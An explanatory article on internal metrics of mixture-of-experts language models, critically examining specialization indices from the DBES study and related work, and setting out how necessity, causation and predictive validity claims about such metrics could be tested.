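# Internal metrics of AI models: diagnosis, performance prediction, and necessary and sufficient conditions

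## What are internal metrics, and what are they used to claim?

An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's weights, activations or routing decisions, without scoring the network's answers. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the model gets right. Researchers often compare the two, but disagree about which conclusions the comparison supports. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how specialized the parts of several large language models were. They concluded that specialization was "necessary but not sufficient" for performance and that their metrics were "not performance predictors", two claims that don't follow from each other.

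### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the two main parts of a standard layer. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total that later layers use. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input are its activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights are set during training and stay fixed when the model is in use.

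A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the standard design, which *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out, the router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores into proportions $g_i(x)$ that sum to one, and keeps the $k$ highest. The layer's output is

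$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The others do no work on that token. Among the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses 8 per token, so that only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers and uses 4 experts out of 32.

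A specialization index is an internal metric of how unevenly a model uses its parts, or of how selectively it uses them across inputs, classes or domains. In mixture-of-experts models, training without intervention tends to make the router use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers usually add a penalty that pushes the model towards even use. The unevenness measured in a finished model is therefore partly the result of a design decision.

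To compare a metric with a benchmark, researchers usually plot one point per model and compute Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, which is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and is near 0 when there is no linear trend. With few models, $r$ is unreliable. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) correlated three internal metrics with three benchmarks across eight models. Seven of the nine coefficients fell between −0.65 and −0.75, yet only one was significant at the usual 5 percent level, even without correcting for the nine tests.

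### Why look inside at all

Internal metrics are appealing partly because they can reduce the work of choosing a pretrained model. Public repositories hold a great many, and trying each one on a new task takes labeled examples and often a round of fitting. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, give this as the motive for metrics that need only the model's activations on unlabeled inputs. They compared such metrics over 260 vision models and six datasets, and found that the reliability of every metric depended on the kind of architecture and on the training objective. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) pursues the same aim for models that turn text into vectors, using the whole sequence of layers, where earlier methods typically used only the final one.

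Activations and routing decisions also exist from the first step of training, long before a model can answer benchmark questions sensibly. Developers could use a metric that changes early to detect trouble or see a capability forming. Barez and colleagues describe how induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, emerge abruptly during training, just as the model becomes sharply better at learning from its context.

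Barez and colleagues note that even one copy of the test questions in the training data can inflate a model's score. Two models can also reach the same answers by different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on this to argue that studying a model's internals could count as evaluation in its own right, provided that the claims made about them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They concede that much current work falls short of this standard.

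Chakraborty and colleagues offer a concrete example of equal scores with unequal insides. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B do about equally well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, but differ markedly in participation ratio, a measure of how evenly activations spread over the directions available to them. If the variances along $K$ independent directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, the ratio is

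$$PR = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when all directions carry the same variance and $1/K$ when one direction carries all of it. Qwen-3B's value is much lower, so its activations occupy a more compact space. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the two models use distinct internal strategies. They may, but a strategy involves more than the spread of activations, which is all the ratio measures.

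### Four claims for one number

An invented metric, the top-ten share, makes it easier to distinguish such inferences. To compute it, we run a set of mathematics questions through an MoE with 128 experts per layer, log the routers' choices, and calculate what fraction of all choices goes to the ten busiest experts in each layer. Perfectly even routing would give 10/128, or about 8 percent. A model that used only ten experts per layer would give 100 percent. If a model scores 40 percent, its developer might want to draw any of four conclusions.

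| Claim | Applied to the top-ten share | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | This model reserves a small group of experts for mathematics | The same experts are just as busy on cookery recipes |
| Prediction | Among models not yet tested, a higher share goes with a higher mathematics score | On new models, the forecast does no better than guessing the average |
| Cause | Raising the share would raise the score | Developers raise the share and the score stays put |
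| Necessity | No model with a low share scores well | A model with a low share and a high score |

Counting router choices is straightforward, but the result is easily misnamed. If the ten experts are used heavily on every kind of text, the count is still a correct measure of concentration, but "mathematical specialization" is the wrong name for it. The metric then lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the property it is named after. It might still predict scores if, for example, long training increases both concentration and mathematical skill. A metric can also measure specialization correctly but fail to predict scores. This could happen if developers set the balancing penalty to suit their hardware, so that the share varies between models for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

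Whether a metric predicts performance is also a separate question from whether changing it would improve performance. In the long-training case, the share predicts scores fairly well, but a developer who raised it by weakening the penalty would gain nothing, because the scores rose from the longer training. Now suppose that raising the share does add two points to any model's score, while differences in size and data shift scores by forty. The correlation between share and score across models could still be close to zero, or even negative if developers with the poorest data relied most on concentrated routing.

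*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap using a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A correlates with B. The next, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one. In the paper's example, an observer can tell from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, which shows that the activations contain information about refusal. Altering those activations still might not make the model refuse, because some earlier process might drive both. The paper finds that published work often reports associations in the language of interventions.

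Necessity is also separate from prediction and causation. Suppose no model with a top-ten share under 15 percent has ever scored above 80, while models over 15 percent score anywhere from 20 to 95. The threshold holds, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among models that all clear it. Or suppose that raising the share always helps, but a model with nearly even routing reaches the same score through better data. Then a high share is a cause of good performance but isn't necessary for it.

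### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome never occurs, and a sufficient condition is one with which it always occurs. Each rules out one combination of condition and outcome. A two-by-two table can show these combinations by sorting models according to whether they have the property and whether they perform well.

| | Property absent | Property present |
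|---|---|---|
| **Good performance** | *a*: empty if the property is necessary | *c* |
| **Poor performance** | *b* | *d*: empty if the property is sufficient |

"Necessary but not sufficient" thus means that *a* is empty and *d* is not. A perfect positive correlation would empty both cells, but a weaker one doesn't settle whether the property is necessary or sufficient. In a made-up sample with 45 models each in *b* and *c* and 5 each in *a* and *d*, the correlation is 0.8, but the property is not necessary because five good models lack it. In another with none in *a*, 5 in *b*, 10 in *c* and 85 in *d*, the correlation is only about 0.08, but the property is necessary because no good model lacks it.

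However, an empty cell is informative only when enough cases could have fallen into it. In the second set of counts, only five models lack the property and only one model in ten performs well, so cell *a* would be empty about 58 percent of the time even if the property made no difference.

Social scientists have worked with such tables for decades. *Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter on comparing cases as sets, defines two ratios for them. Inclusion, *c*/(*a* + *c*), is the share of successes that have the property, and strict necessity requires it to be 1. Coverage, *c*/(*c* + *d*), is the share of cases with the property that succeed. It helps identify conditions that are necessary but uninteresting, as air is for fire. In the chapter's illustration, a perfectly necessary condition has a coverage of 5/125, or 4 percent. An internal metric could easily have similarly low coverage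 if nearly every working model passes the threshold.

Whether a condition looks necessary or sufficient can depend on where the threshold is set. In the chapter's real example, the question is whether economic development was necessary for democracies to survive, in a dataset of 18 cases. Eight democracies survived, and all eight had at least a moderate level of development, as did two that failed. At that threshold, development looks necessary but not sufficient. If the threshold is raised to the highest level of development, only five of the eight survivors meet it, but no failures do, so development looks sufficient but not necessary. Metrics and benchmark scores are both continuous, so anyone who calls a metric necessary has to state how high a value is needed for how good a score.

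A necessity claim also needs a domain, the set of cases it covers. *Theory*, a chapter from a guide to necessary condition analysis, recommends trying to imagine a case that has the outcome without the condition, and using any exceptions to define the domain. Many language models without experts answer benchmark questions well, so expert specialization can be necessary for this only among mixture-of-experts models.

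None of this yet involves causes. In textbook logic, if a property is necessary for good performance, then good performance is sufficient for the property. That sounds backwards, since a high score doesn't give a model its specialized experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) traces the oddity to an ambiguity between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking that it is so. Its example is a man called Lambert, whose presence goes with good seminars. His contributions may make them good, or he may just have a knack for picking good ones, in which case his attendance is excellent evidence that a seminar is good but does not improve it. An empty cell *a* is likewise consistent with the property causing good performance or only being evidence of it. For a claim of necessary cause, *Theory* also requires that the condition come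 before the outcome and that there be an account of why nothing else could make up for its absence.

### One model or many

The cases so far have been whole models, but interpretability researchers mostly use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe a component inside a single model. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. The cases are then runs of one network under different conditions, and the evidence comes from ablation (switching a component off) and activation patching (copying its activity from one run into another). Wang and colleagues, by contrast, apply "necessary but not sufficient" to a property that differs between whole models.

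Results do not carry over from one level to the other. Suppose an engineer switches off the ten busiest experts in the 40 percent model and its mathematics collapses. Those experts were necessary to that model, but this doesn't show that concentrated models do better at mathematics than models that spread the work evenly. An evenly routed model might score just as high without relying on any such group. A failed ablation doesn't refute a claim about models in general either. If the engineer switches off one busy expert and performance doesn't change, other experts may have compensated, and the model is about as concentrated as it was before. Concentration is a pattern in how the model uses all its experts, so testing whether good performance requires it means finding or building models that lack it.

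## What does a specialization index measure?

A specialization index reduces many routing decisions to one number, so very different routers can have the same index. Its construct validity therefore depends on which differences between routers its formula reflects.

Wang and colleagues designed the DBES suite (Domain Bench for Expert Specialty) to measure specialization separately from accuracy. They give the example of the string "9.11", which is a decimal in a sum and a version number in a software manual. A model gains little from having many experts if its router sends the string to the same ones in both settings.

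The routing logs come from five models: Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-Thinking (a version trained to write out its reasoning before answering), Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from nine datasets in seven domains: mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance, code, and a "knowledge" domain consisting of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The datasets range from 30 competition problems to 1,815 medical exam questions. Logging adds almost no computation to a benchmark run, since the model has to route every token anyway.

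### Five indices from one log

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues count how many tokens the router in layer $i$ sends to expert $j$, and divide by the layer's total to get a share $p_{ij}$. Routing specialization is the distance of these shares from perfectly even use, averaged over the $L$ layers. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With $E$ experts per layer,

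$$S_{spec} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{E} p_{ij}\ln(E\,p_{ij})$$

Even use gives 0. Domain isolation compares datasets with each other. If $P^{(A)}$ is the full table of shares for dataset $A$, and there are $N$ datasets,

$$S_{iso}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\cos\left(P^{(A)},P^{(B)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two datasets use the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they have no expert in common.

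Normalized effective rank has the same form as the participation ratio but uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the table of shares, which are the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the table.

$$R_{eff} = \frac{1}{\min(L,E)}\,\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The routing stiffness score multiplies the router's weights by random signs $s_{ie}$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and averages over $m$ inputs:

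$$R_{RSS} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{mE}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{e=1}^{E} s_{ie}\,G_e(x_i)\right]$$

where $G_e(x_i)$ is the weight on expert $e$ for input $x_i$. Wang and colleagues take a low score to mean that the router is "stiff", following the content of the text and ignoring noise. Finally, n-gram expertise is the share of runs of $n$ consecutive tokens during which at least one expert stays active throughout. A variant counts groups of experts instead of single ones.

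Two of these indices clearly separate the models into the same two groups. Routing specialization averages between 0.70 and 0.79 for the three Qwen3 models, but only 0.34 for GLM-4.6 and 0.24 for DeepSeek-R1. Average isolation is 0.50 to 0.56 for the Qwen3 models, 0.36 for GLM-4.6 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models as modular, with separate experts for separate domains, and the other two as distributed, with experts that collaborate across domains. They also correlated the indices with benchmark scores, but interpreting those correlations requires knowing what the indices measure.

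### Concentration and separation

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses one per token, and receives equal amounts of text from four domains. One router sends every token to expert 1, while another sends each domain to a different expert. Both use exactly one expert within each domain, so both have the highest possible routing specialization, ln 4 (about 1.39), even though only the second has specialized by domain in the ordinary sense.

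Isolation does distinguish the two. So does mutual information, which measures how much knowing the domain reduces uncertainty about the expert. If $w_d$ is domain $d$'s share of the text, $p(e|d)$ is expert $e$'s share within that domain and $p(e)$ its share overall, then

$$I = \sum_d w_d \sum_e p(e|d)\,\ln\frac{p(e|d)}{p(e)}$$

| Router | Routing specialization | Isolation | Mutual information |
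|---|---|---|---|
| All text to expert 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| One expert per domain | 1.39 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 70% of every domain to expert 1, 10% to each other expert | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of each domain to its own expert, 10% to each other expert | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The first and last columns are related exactly. Averaged over domains, a layer's routing specialization equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence of the layer's overall expert use from even use. The index therefore adds general unevenness to separation between domains, so, like the top-ten share, it rises when a few experts become heavily used on every kind of text.

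Isolation avoids this problem but has others. It isn't independent of concentration, because a router that uses all experts evenly has nearly the same shares for every dataset, so its isolation must be low. The two indices therefore move together in the DBES results partly because of how they are defined. Isolation also rises quickly. In the last row of the table it is 0.69, while mutual information is only a third of its maximum.

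Isolation also depends on which datasets are compared. The two medical datasets are parts of the same exam collection. Qwen3-235B's isolation on medicine is 0.58, averaged over eight comparisons, including one between the two medical datasets. If the router treats these two alike, that comparison scores zero, and the average isolation from the other seven datasets is about 0.66.

In all five models, Humanity's Last Exam has the lowest isolation, as one would expect of a collection that draws on many subjects. This supports the metric, as Wang and colleagues say, but an index that responded only to vocabulary would also give Humanity's Last Exam the lowest score.

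Wang and colleagues recorded routing on the tokens each model generated, so no two models routed the same text, which makes the models harder to compare. On medicine, routing specialization is 0.90 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 1.09 for the Thinking version. The difference is much larger in the last layer, 0.82 against 1.90. They infer that training in step-by-step reasoning made the routing more specialized. But this training also changes what the model writes, and an unchanged router could choose different experts for different words. Running both models on the same fixed text would distinguish between these explanations.

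### Scales that differ between models

A model that uses $k$ different experts for each token can't give any one expert more than $1/k$ of its choices. The highest possible routing specialization is therefore $\ln(E/k)$, which depends on the architecture. Wang and colleagues multiply the shares by a factor meant to remove this dependence, but the next step rescales each row to sum to one, which cancels the factor.

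| Model | Experts used | Ceiling | Average score | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | 2.77 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 2.77 | 0.79 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 2.77 | 0.76 | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | 8 of 160 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 7% |

The correction widens the gap here. Qwen3-235B scores about three times as high as DeepSeek-R1 on the raw index and four times as high relative to the ceiling. If two models had closer scores, the correction could reverse their order.

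The effective rank formula divides by the number of layers, and this changes which of two Qwen3 models scores higher. Qwen3-235B averages 0.28 and Qwen3-30B-Instruct averages 0.44, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model contains many redundant experts working in fixed cliques. But the larger model has 94 layers and the smaller has 48. Without the division, the values are about 26 and 21, so the larger model shows slightly more independent patterns.

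A deeper problem is that the index depends on how the experts are numbered. Each row of the matrix is a layer and each column is an expert number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in the next. For example, a model might have two layers with two experts each, where each layer sends everything to one expert. If both favored experts are number 1, the normalized effective rank is 0.5. Swapping the two expert numbers in the second layer raises it to 1 without changing what the network computes, so the index doesn't measure a property of the model alone.

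### What the stiffness score measures

The random signs in the stiffness score are independent of the router, and each is positive as often as negative, so every term in the sum averages to zero, as does the whole expression. This is true of any fixed router, trained or untrained. Rademacher complexity, the quantity from learning theory that inspired the score, avoids this because it uses the function in some class that best fits each set of random signs, while the score uses one fixed router.

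The published values are small positive numbers that depend on the number of Monte Carlo samples, the random draws used to estimate an average. For Qwen3-30B they are $3.99\times10^{-5}$ at 500 samples, $2.00\times10^{-5}$ at 1,000 and $1.00\times10^{-5}$ at 2,000. Each value multiplied by its sample size is about 0.02, so another doubling would presumably halve the score again. This pattern looks more like a fixed total divided by the number of samples than ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, by 29 percent per doubling. Wang and colleagues instead describe the values as robust convergence toward a magnitude of $10^{-5}$ and as a sign of highly structured routing.

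At 1,000 samples, the five models' scores range only from 1.74 to 2.16 times $10^{-5}$, a smaller difference than one doubling produces. If these differences reflect chance alignment between signs and weights, a more decisive router would typically get a higher score, although Wang and colleagues treat a low score as indicating specialization. Chance alignment is typically larger for a router that puts all its weight on one expert than for one that spreads it evenly, by a factor of about 11 with 128 experts.

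For two neighboring tokens, the reported n-gram averages for the Qwen3 models are 22 to 25 percent, which is below chance. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for every token, two neighboring tokens would share at least one expert 41 percent of the time. Either these routers tend to avoid repeating an expert, or the calculation used a stricter rule than the definition, such as counting only the top expert for each token. For runs of ten tokens, the reported shares are mostly under 2 percent but still far above chance, so some experts stay active over longer stretches of text.

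Indices that measure the same property should roughly agree on which models have it. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest stiffness score of the five models, which should make it the most specialized, but it also has the lowest routing specialization and isolation, which should make it the least specialized. At least one of these indices, most likely the stiffness score, is measuring something else.

### The standing committee

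In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a model from the same Qwen3-30B family and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weight on each expert and listed the experts with the highest averages, as many as the model uses per token. They then compared the domains' lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.87 in all three models. For lists of eight, sharing seven experts gives 0.78 and sharing all eight gives 1, so most pairs of domains had nearly identical lists.

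The team took the experts that made the list in over 80 percent of domains and selected those with the best combination of high average rank and low variation in rank, a group they call the standing committee. In the layers they present, the committee has two to five members and receives 30 to 70 percent of the routing weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts receive 67 percent. Tokens such as "the", "Which" and question marks consistently go to committee members, while technical terms are spread across many other experts.

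The same kind of model looks modular in one study and centralized in the other, probably in large part because the two teams examined different tokens. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues read the router's weights at the last token of each prompt. In a multiple-choice test, that token is likely to be the same piece of formatting in every subject, which would favor the same experts whatever the question was about. The DBES team averaged over all the tokens of answers to nine datasets that differ in format as well as subject, which would push their results toward separation. Neither study's number is a general estimate of how much the model's experts specialize by domain.

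The committees also depend on how many experts OLMoE uses per token. When the team changed this number from eight to six and identified the committees again, only 39 percent of the original members remained. With twelve experts per token, fewer than 30 percent remained.

To test whether the committees matter, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 percent to 12 percent when they suppressed the committee in an early layer, to 9 percent for a middle layer and to 3 percent for a late one, and the model often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically repeat the test with other experts. Since the committee takes most of a layer's routing weight, removing it is a large disturbance, and suppressing equally busy experts outside it might have lowered accuracy as much.

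### Specialized in what?

Both teams asked whether experts divide the work by subject, using categories that people chose, but an expert could be highly selective in some other way. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) derived categories from the model itself by clustering its output vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related tokens. Its specialization score compares the mix of tokens handled by an expert with that of its whole layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1.

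The index compares an expert's mix of domains with the layer's mix, so an expert that receives every token doesn't count as specialized. In the four-expert example, with domains in place of token clusters, expert 1 in the undivided router scores 0 because its mix is the same as the layer's. An expert with a domain to itself scores 0.55. An expert that handles few tokens can look specialized by chance, so Herbst and colleagues also simulated experts that draw the same number of tokens at random.

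Herbst and colleagues computed the score over a million tokens in OLMoE, both for the tokens experts receive and for the tokens their outputs make more likely. In late layers the output score rises steeply, and it is much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than specialize in broad domains. The comparison between cluster counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because finer categories raise the score almost automatically. By the standard formula, an expert that served exactly one of ten equal clusters would score 0.76, and one that served a single cluster out of 5,000 would score almost 1. The gap also widens with depth, which is more informative because the number of clusters is the same in every layer.

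For more concrete evidence, they had a language model describe each expert's role in one sentence, based on the 20 text passages in which the expert contributed most. Another model then used the description to pick out new passages in which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Others complete chemical suffixes or respond to the administrative geography of Iran, though one comes close to a domain specialist, in patents and legal documents. The descriptions may not cover an expert's routine work, because they are based on passages in which it was most active.

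In a further test, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts that should trigger a particular expert in OLMoE. That expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. It was inactive 80 percent of the time on prompts written for other experts, but this isn't evidence of selectivity, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token and an expert chosen at random would be inactive 87.5 percent of the time. The evidence of selectivity comes from the prompts written to trigger the expert.

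If a single expert can hold several narrow skills, an index that treats it as one unit will miss some of the organization. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at neurons, the hundreds of small units inside each expert. They scored the importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on a body of text as

$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\;\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

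where $p^e(t)$ is the routing weight on the expert at token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_i^e$ is the vector through which it affects the layer's output. They did this in six models for nine kinds of text, such as medical multiple-choice questions and mathematical solutions, with 128 documents of each kind split into two halves.

Zhou and colleagues compared the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer across texts. Two halves of one kind of text had 58 to 74 percent of these neurons in common, depending on the model. Different kinds of text had 15 to 24 percent in common, and chance would give about 6 percent. The two halves could overlap partly because the model uses the same experts for both, so the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each expert kept the same number of top neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The observed overlap was 22 to 40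 percentage points higher, so the same neurons also recur within experts.

They then considered only neurons that were important for exactly one text domain. For a given domain, 13 to 23 percent of experts had a disproportionate number of these neurons, and together they contained 66 to 83 percent of them. Experts with more of a domain's neurons tended to receive more of its tokens, with median rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. When the team adjusted each neuron's score for how often the router used its expert, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Expert-level routing therefore contains information about domains, but it is imprecise because an expert can serve several domains with different neurons.

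"Domain" is still a loose term, because it can mix subject with question format. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with text that called for longer answers on the same subject. The top neurons overlapped by 35 percent across the two formats, compared with 61 to 67 percent within a format. DBES also uses different formats for different subjects, so some of its isolation may come from question format.

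Between neighboring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the importance ranking of experts barely changed (median correlation 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). The neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints correlated at only 0.34. A developer tracking an expert-level index during training could therefore see it stay flat while the organization inside the experts was still changing.

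### Different structure, same function

Routing indices describe which parts of a model are active, but people usually want to know what those parts do. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how the two are related in a network small enough to control. The network had two halves of 100 neurons, and each half saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialize in its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied how many of the possible connections between the halves were present, from one in each direction to all 10,000.

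Specialization between the network's two halves was measured in three ways. The first retrained a small output stage to see how well each half could identify each digit. The second searched for the 5 percent of the network's weights that best recognized a given digit and checked which half they were in. The third tested whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed. All three measures rose as connections between the halves became sparser, which is good evidence that they share an underlying property. But two of them stayed low until fewer than 1 percent of the possible connections remained, and the weight search also showed little specialization until the halves were largely separate. A network's wiring could therefore look clearly modular while both halves did much the same work.

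Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar gap in language models. They studied circuits, small sets of connections between components that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. In their task, the model sees A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should predict D by copying from the earlier text. They built four versions of the task, each with words from a different frequency range, and a fifth that mixed them. They ran an automated circuit search three times on each version in each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

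Circuits for the same frequency range resembled each other slightly more than circuits for different ranges, and in the largest model only 15 percent of the connections appeared in all five conditions. To test whether the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one range. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that range and by 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other ranges was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the circuit's own range. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99 percent of the full circuits' accuracy.

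The paper calls this phantom specialization, meaning differences in structure without corresponding differences in function. Repeated searches on the same frequency range also produced different circuits that worked equally well. This suggests that the model contains redundant routes and that small variations in the data determine which ones a search keeps.

The study used small models without experts on one simple task, and word frequency is a subtler difference than that between law and medicine. It doesn't show that the separation between domains in Qwen3 is illusory, but it does show what evidence would be needed to rule that out. One could force legal text through the experts that medical text normally uses, and compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from using randomly chosen experts that are normally used just as often. If accuracy fell no more for legal answers than for medical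 answers under the same routing, high isolation would describe which experts process the tokens without showing that those experts have different skills.

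## What must an internal metric show before it counts as a performance predictor?

When psychologists began using tests to select employees and diagnose patients, they had to work out when a measurement counts as a predictor. Their standards apply to internal metrics with few changes.

### Known scores and unseen models

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to check a test against a criterion, the outcome the tester cares about. The investigator gives the test, measures the criterion independently for the same people, and correlates the two. If the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, the correlation is evidence of predictive validity. If both are measured at about the same time, it is evidence of concurrent validity, which matters when one test might replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place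 of dictation. A test can pass one check and fail the other, so Cronbach and Meehl hold that investigators validate particular inferences from a test rather than the test itself. Test developers now apply the same rule by looking for separate evidence for each use of a score.

By this definition, the correlations in DBES are concurrent, because Wang and colleagues compared indices and scores that they already had. Some researchers call such results "predictive". In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) claim "high predictive validity" for a metric of the associations that language models make between words. They compute the metric from three models' next-word probabilities and compare it with the same models' output. For one model, the metric had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's pleasantness ratings of 399 words. This concurrent result is useful for judging which words that model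 will call pleasant. But all 399 cases come from one model, so the result doesn't show that the metric would place a fourth model correctly among the first three.

Scores that a researcher already has are a weaker test because the researcher can adjust the analysis to fit them. Computing a metric involves choosing the layers, the text and the way of averaging, and the researcher may keep whichever choices give the best correlation. With eight models, a metric unrelated to performance has a 5 percent chance of a correlation beyond ±0.71. Someone who tries twenty such metrics, all independent of each other, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one correlation that strong, and it would probably disappear on eight new models.

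Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory from predictive uses of statistics. Explanatory work tests a hypothesis on existing data, while predictive work has to succeed on new cases, so researchers should judge it on holdout data that was not used for fitting. Shmueli calls it a common misconception that a strong relation in the fitted data implies predictive power. She cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found only 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those did proper predictive modeling or testing.

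Even a correct explanation can forecast badly. Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a forecast $\hat f(x)$ into three parts:

$$E\left[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

The error in predicting a model's performance from internal metrics comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise in the outcome remains whatever formula is used. Bias comes from using the wrong formula, and variance comes from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Adding a relevant metric reduces the bias but increases the variance, because the researcher has one more coefficient to estimate. With only a dozen models, the increase in variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

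A predictor must also be available when the forecast is made. In Shmueli's example, the barrel may help explain a wine's quality, but it can't help forecast that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, in DBES, Wang and colleagues record routing while a model answers the benchmark questions, so the answers already exist by the time anyone can compute an index. The index could save running a benchmark only if routing on one set of questions forecast scores on another. It might also help where nobody has an answer key.

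### A test procedure

Suppose a developer wants to show that the top-ten share predicts mathematics scores. This invented metric measures how much routing goes to the ten busiest experts in each layer. A fair test would go as follows.

1. Write down the text to run, the layers to include, the way of averaging and the expected direction before looking at any scores. If the developer has predicted that a higher share goes with a higher score, a strong negative correlation is a failed prediction, even if it is interesting.
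2. Divide the models by family, and keep some whole families for the test. Models from one family often share training data and design. In DBES, the three Qwen3 models have nearly the same routing specialization, so a formula fitted on two of them would face little challenge from the third.
3. On the remaining families, fit a baseline formula that uses only cheaper information, such as total and active parameters, training compute, and loss (how badly the model predicts ordinary text). Measure loss per byte, because models divide text into tokens differently. Then fit a second formula that adds the metric.
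4. Freeze both formulas and forecast the scores of the held-out models, preferably before anyone runs the benchmark on them.
5. Report the typical error of both sets of forecasts in benchmark points, along with their correlations with the actual scores.

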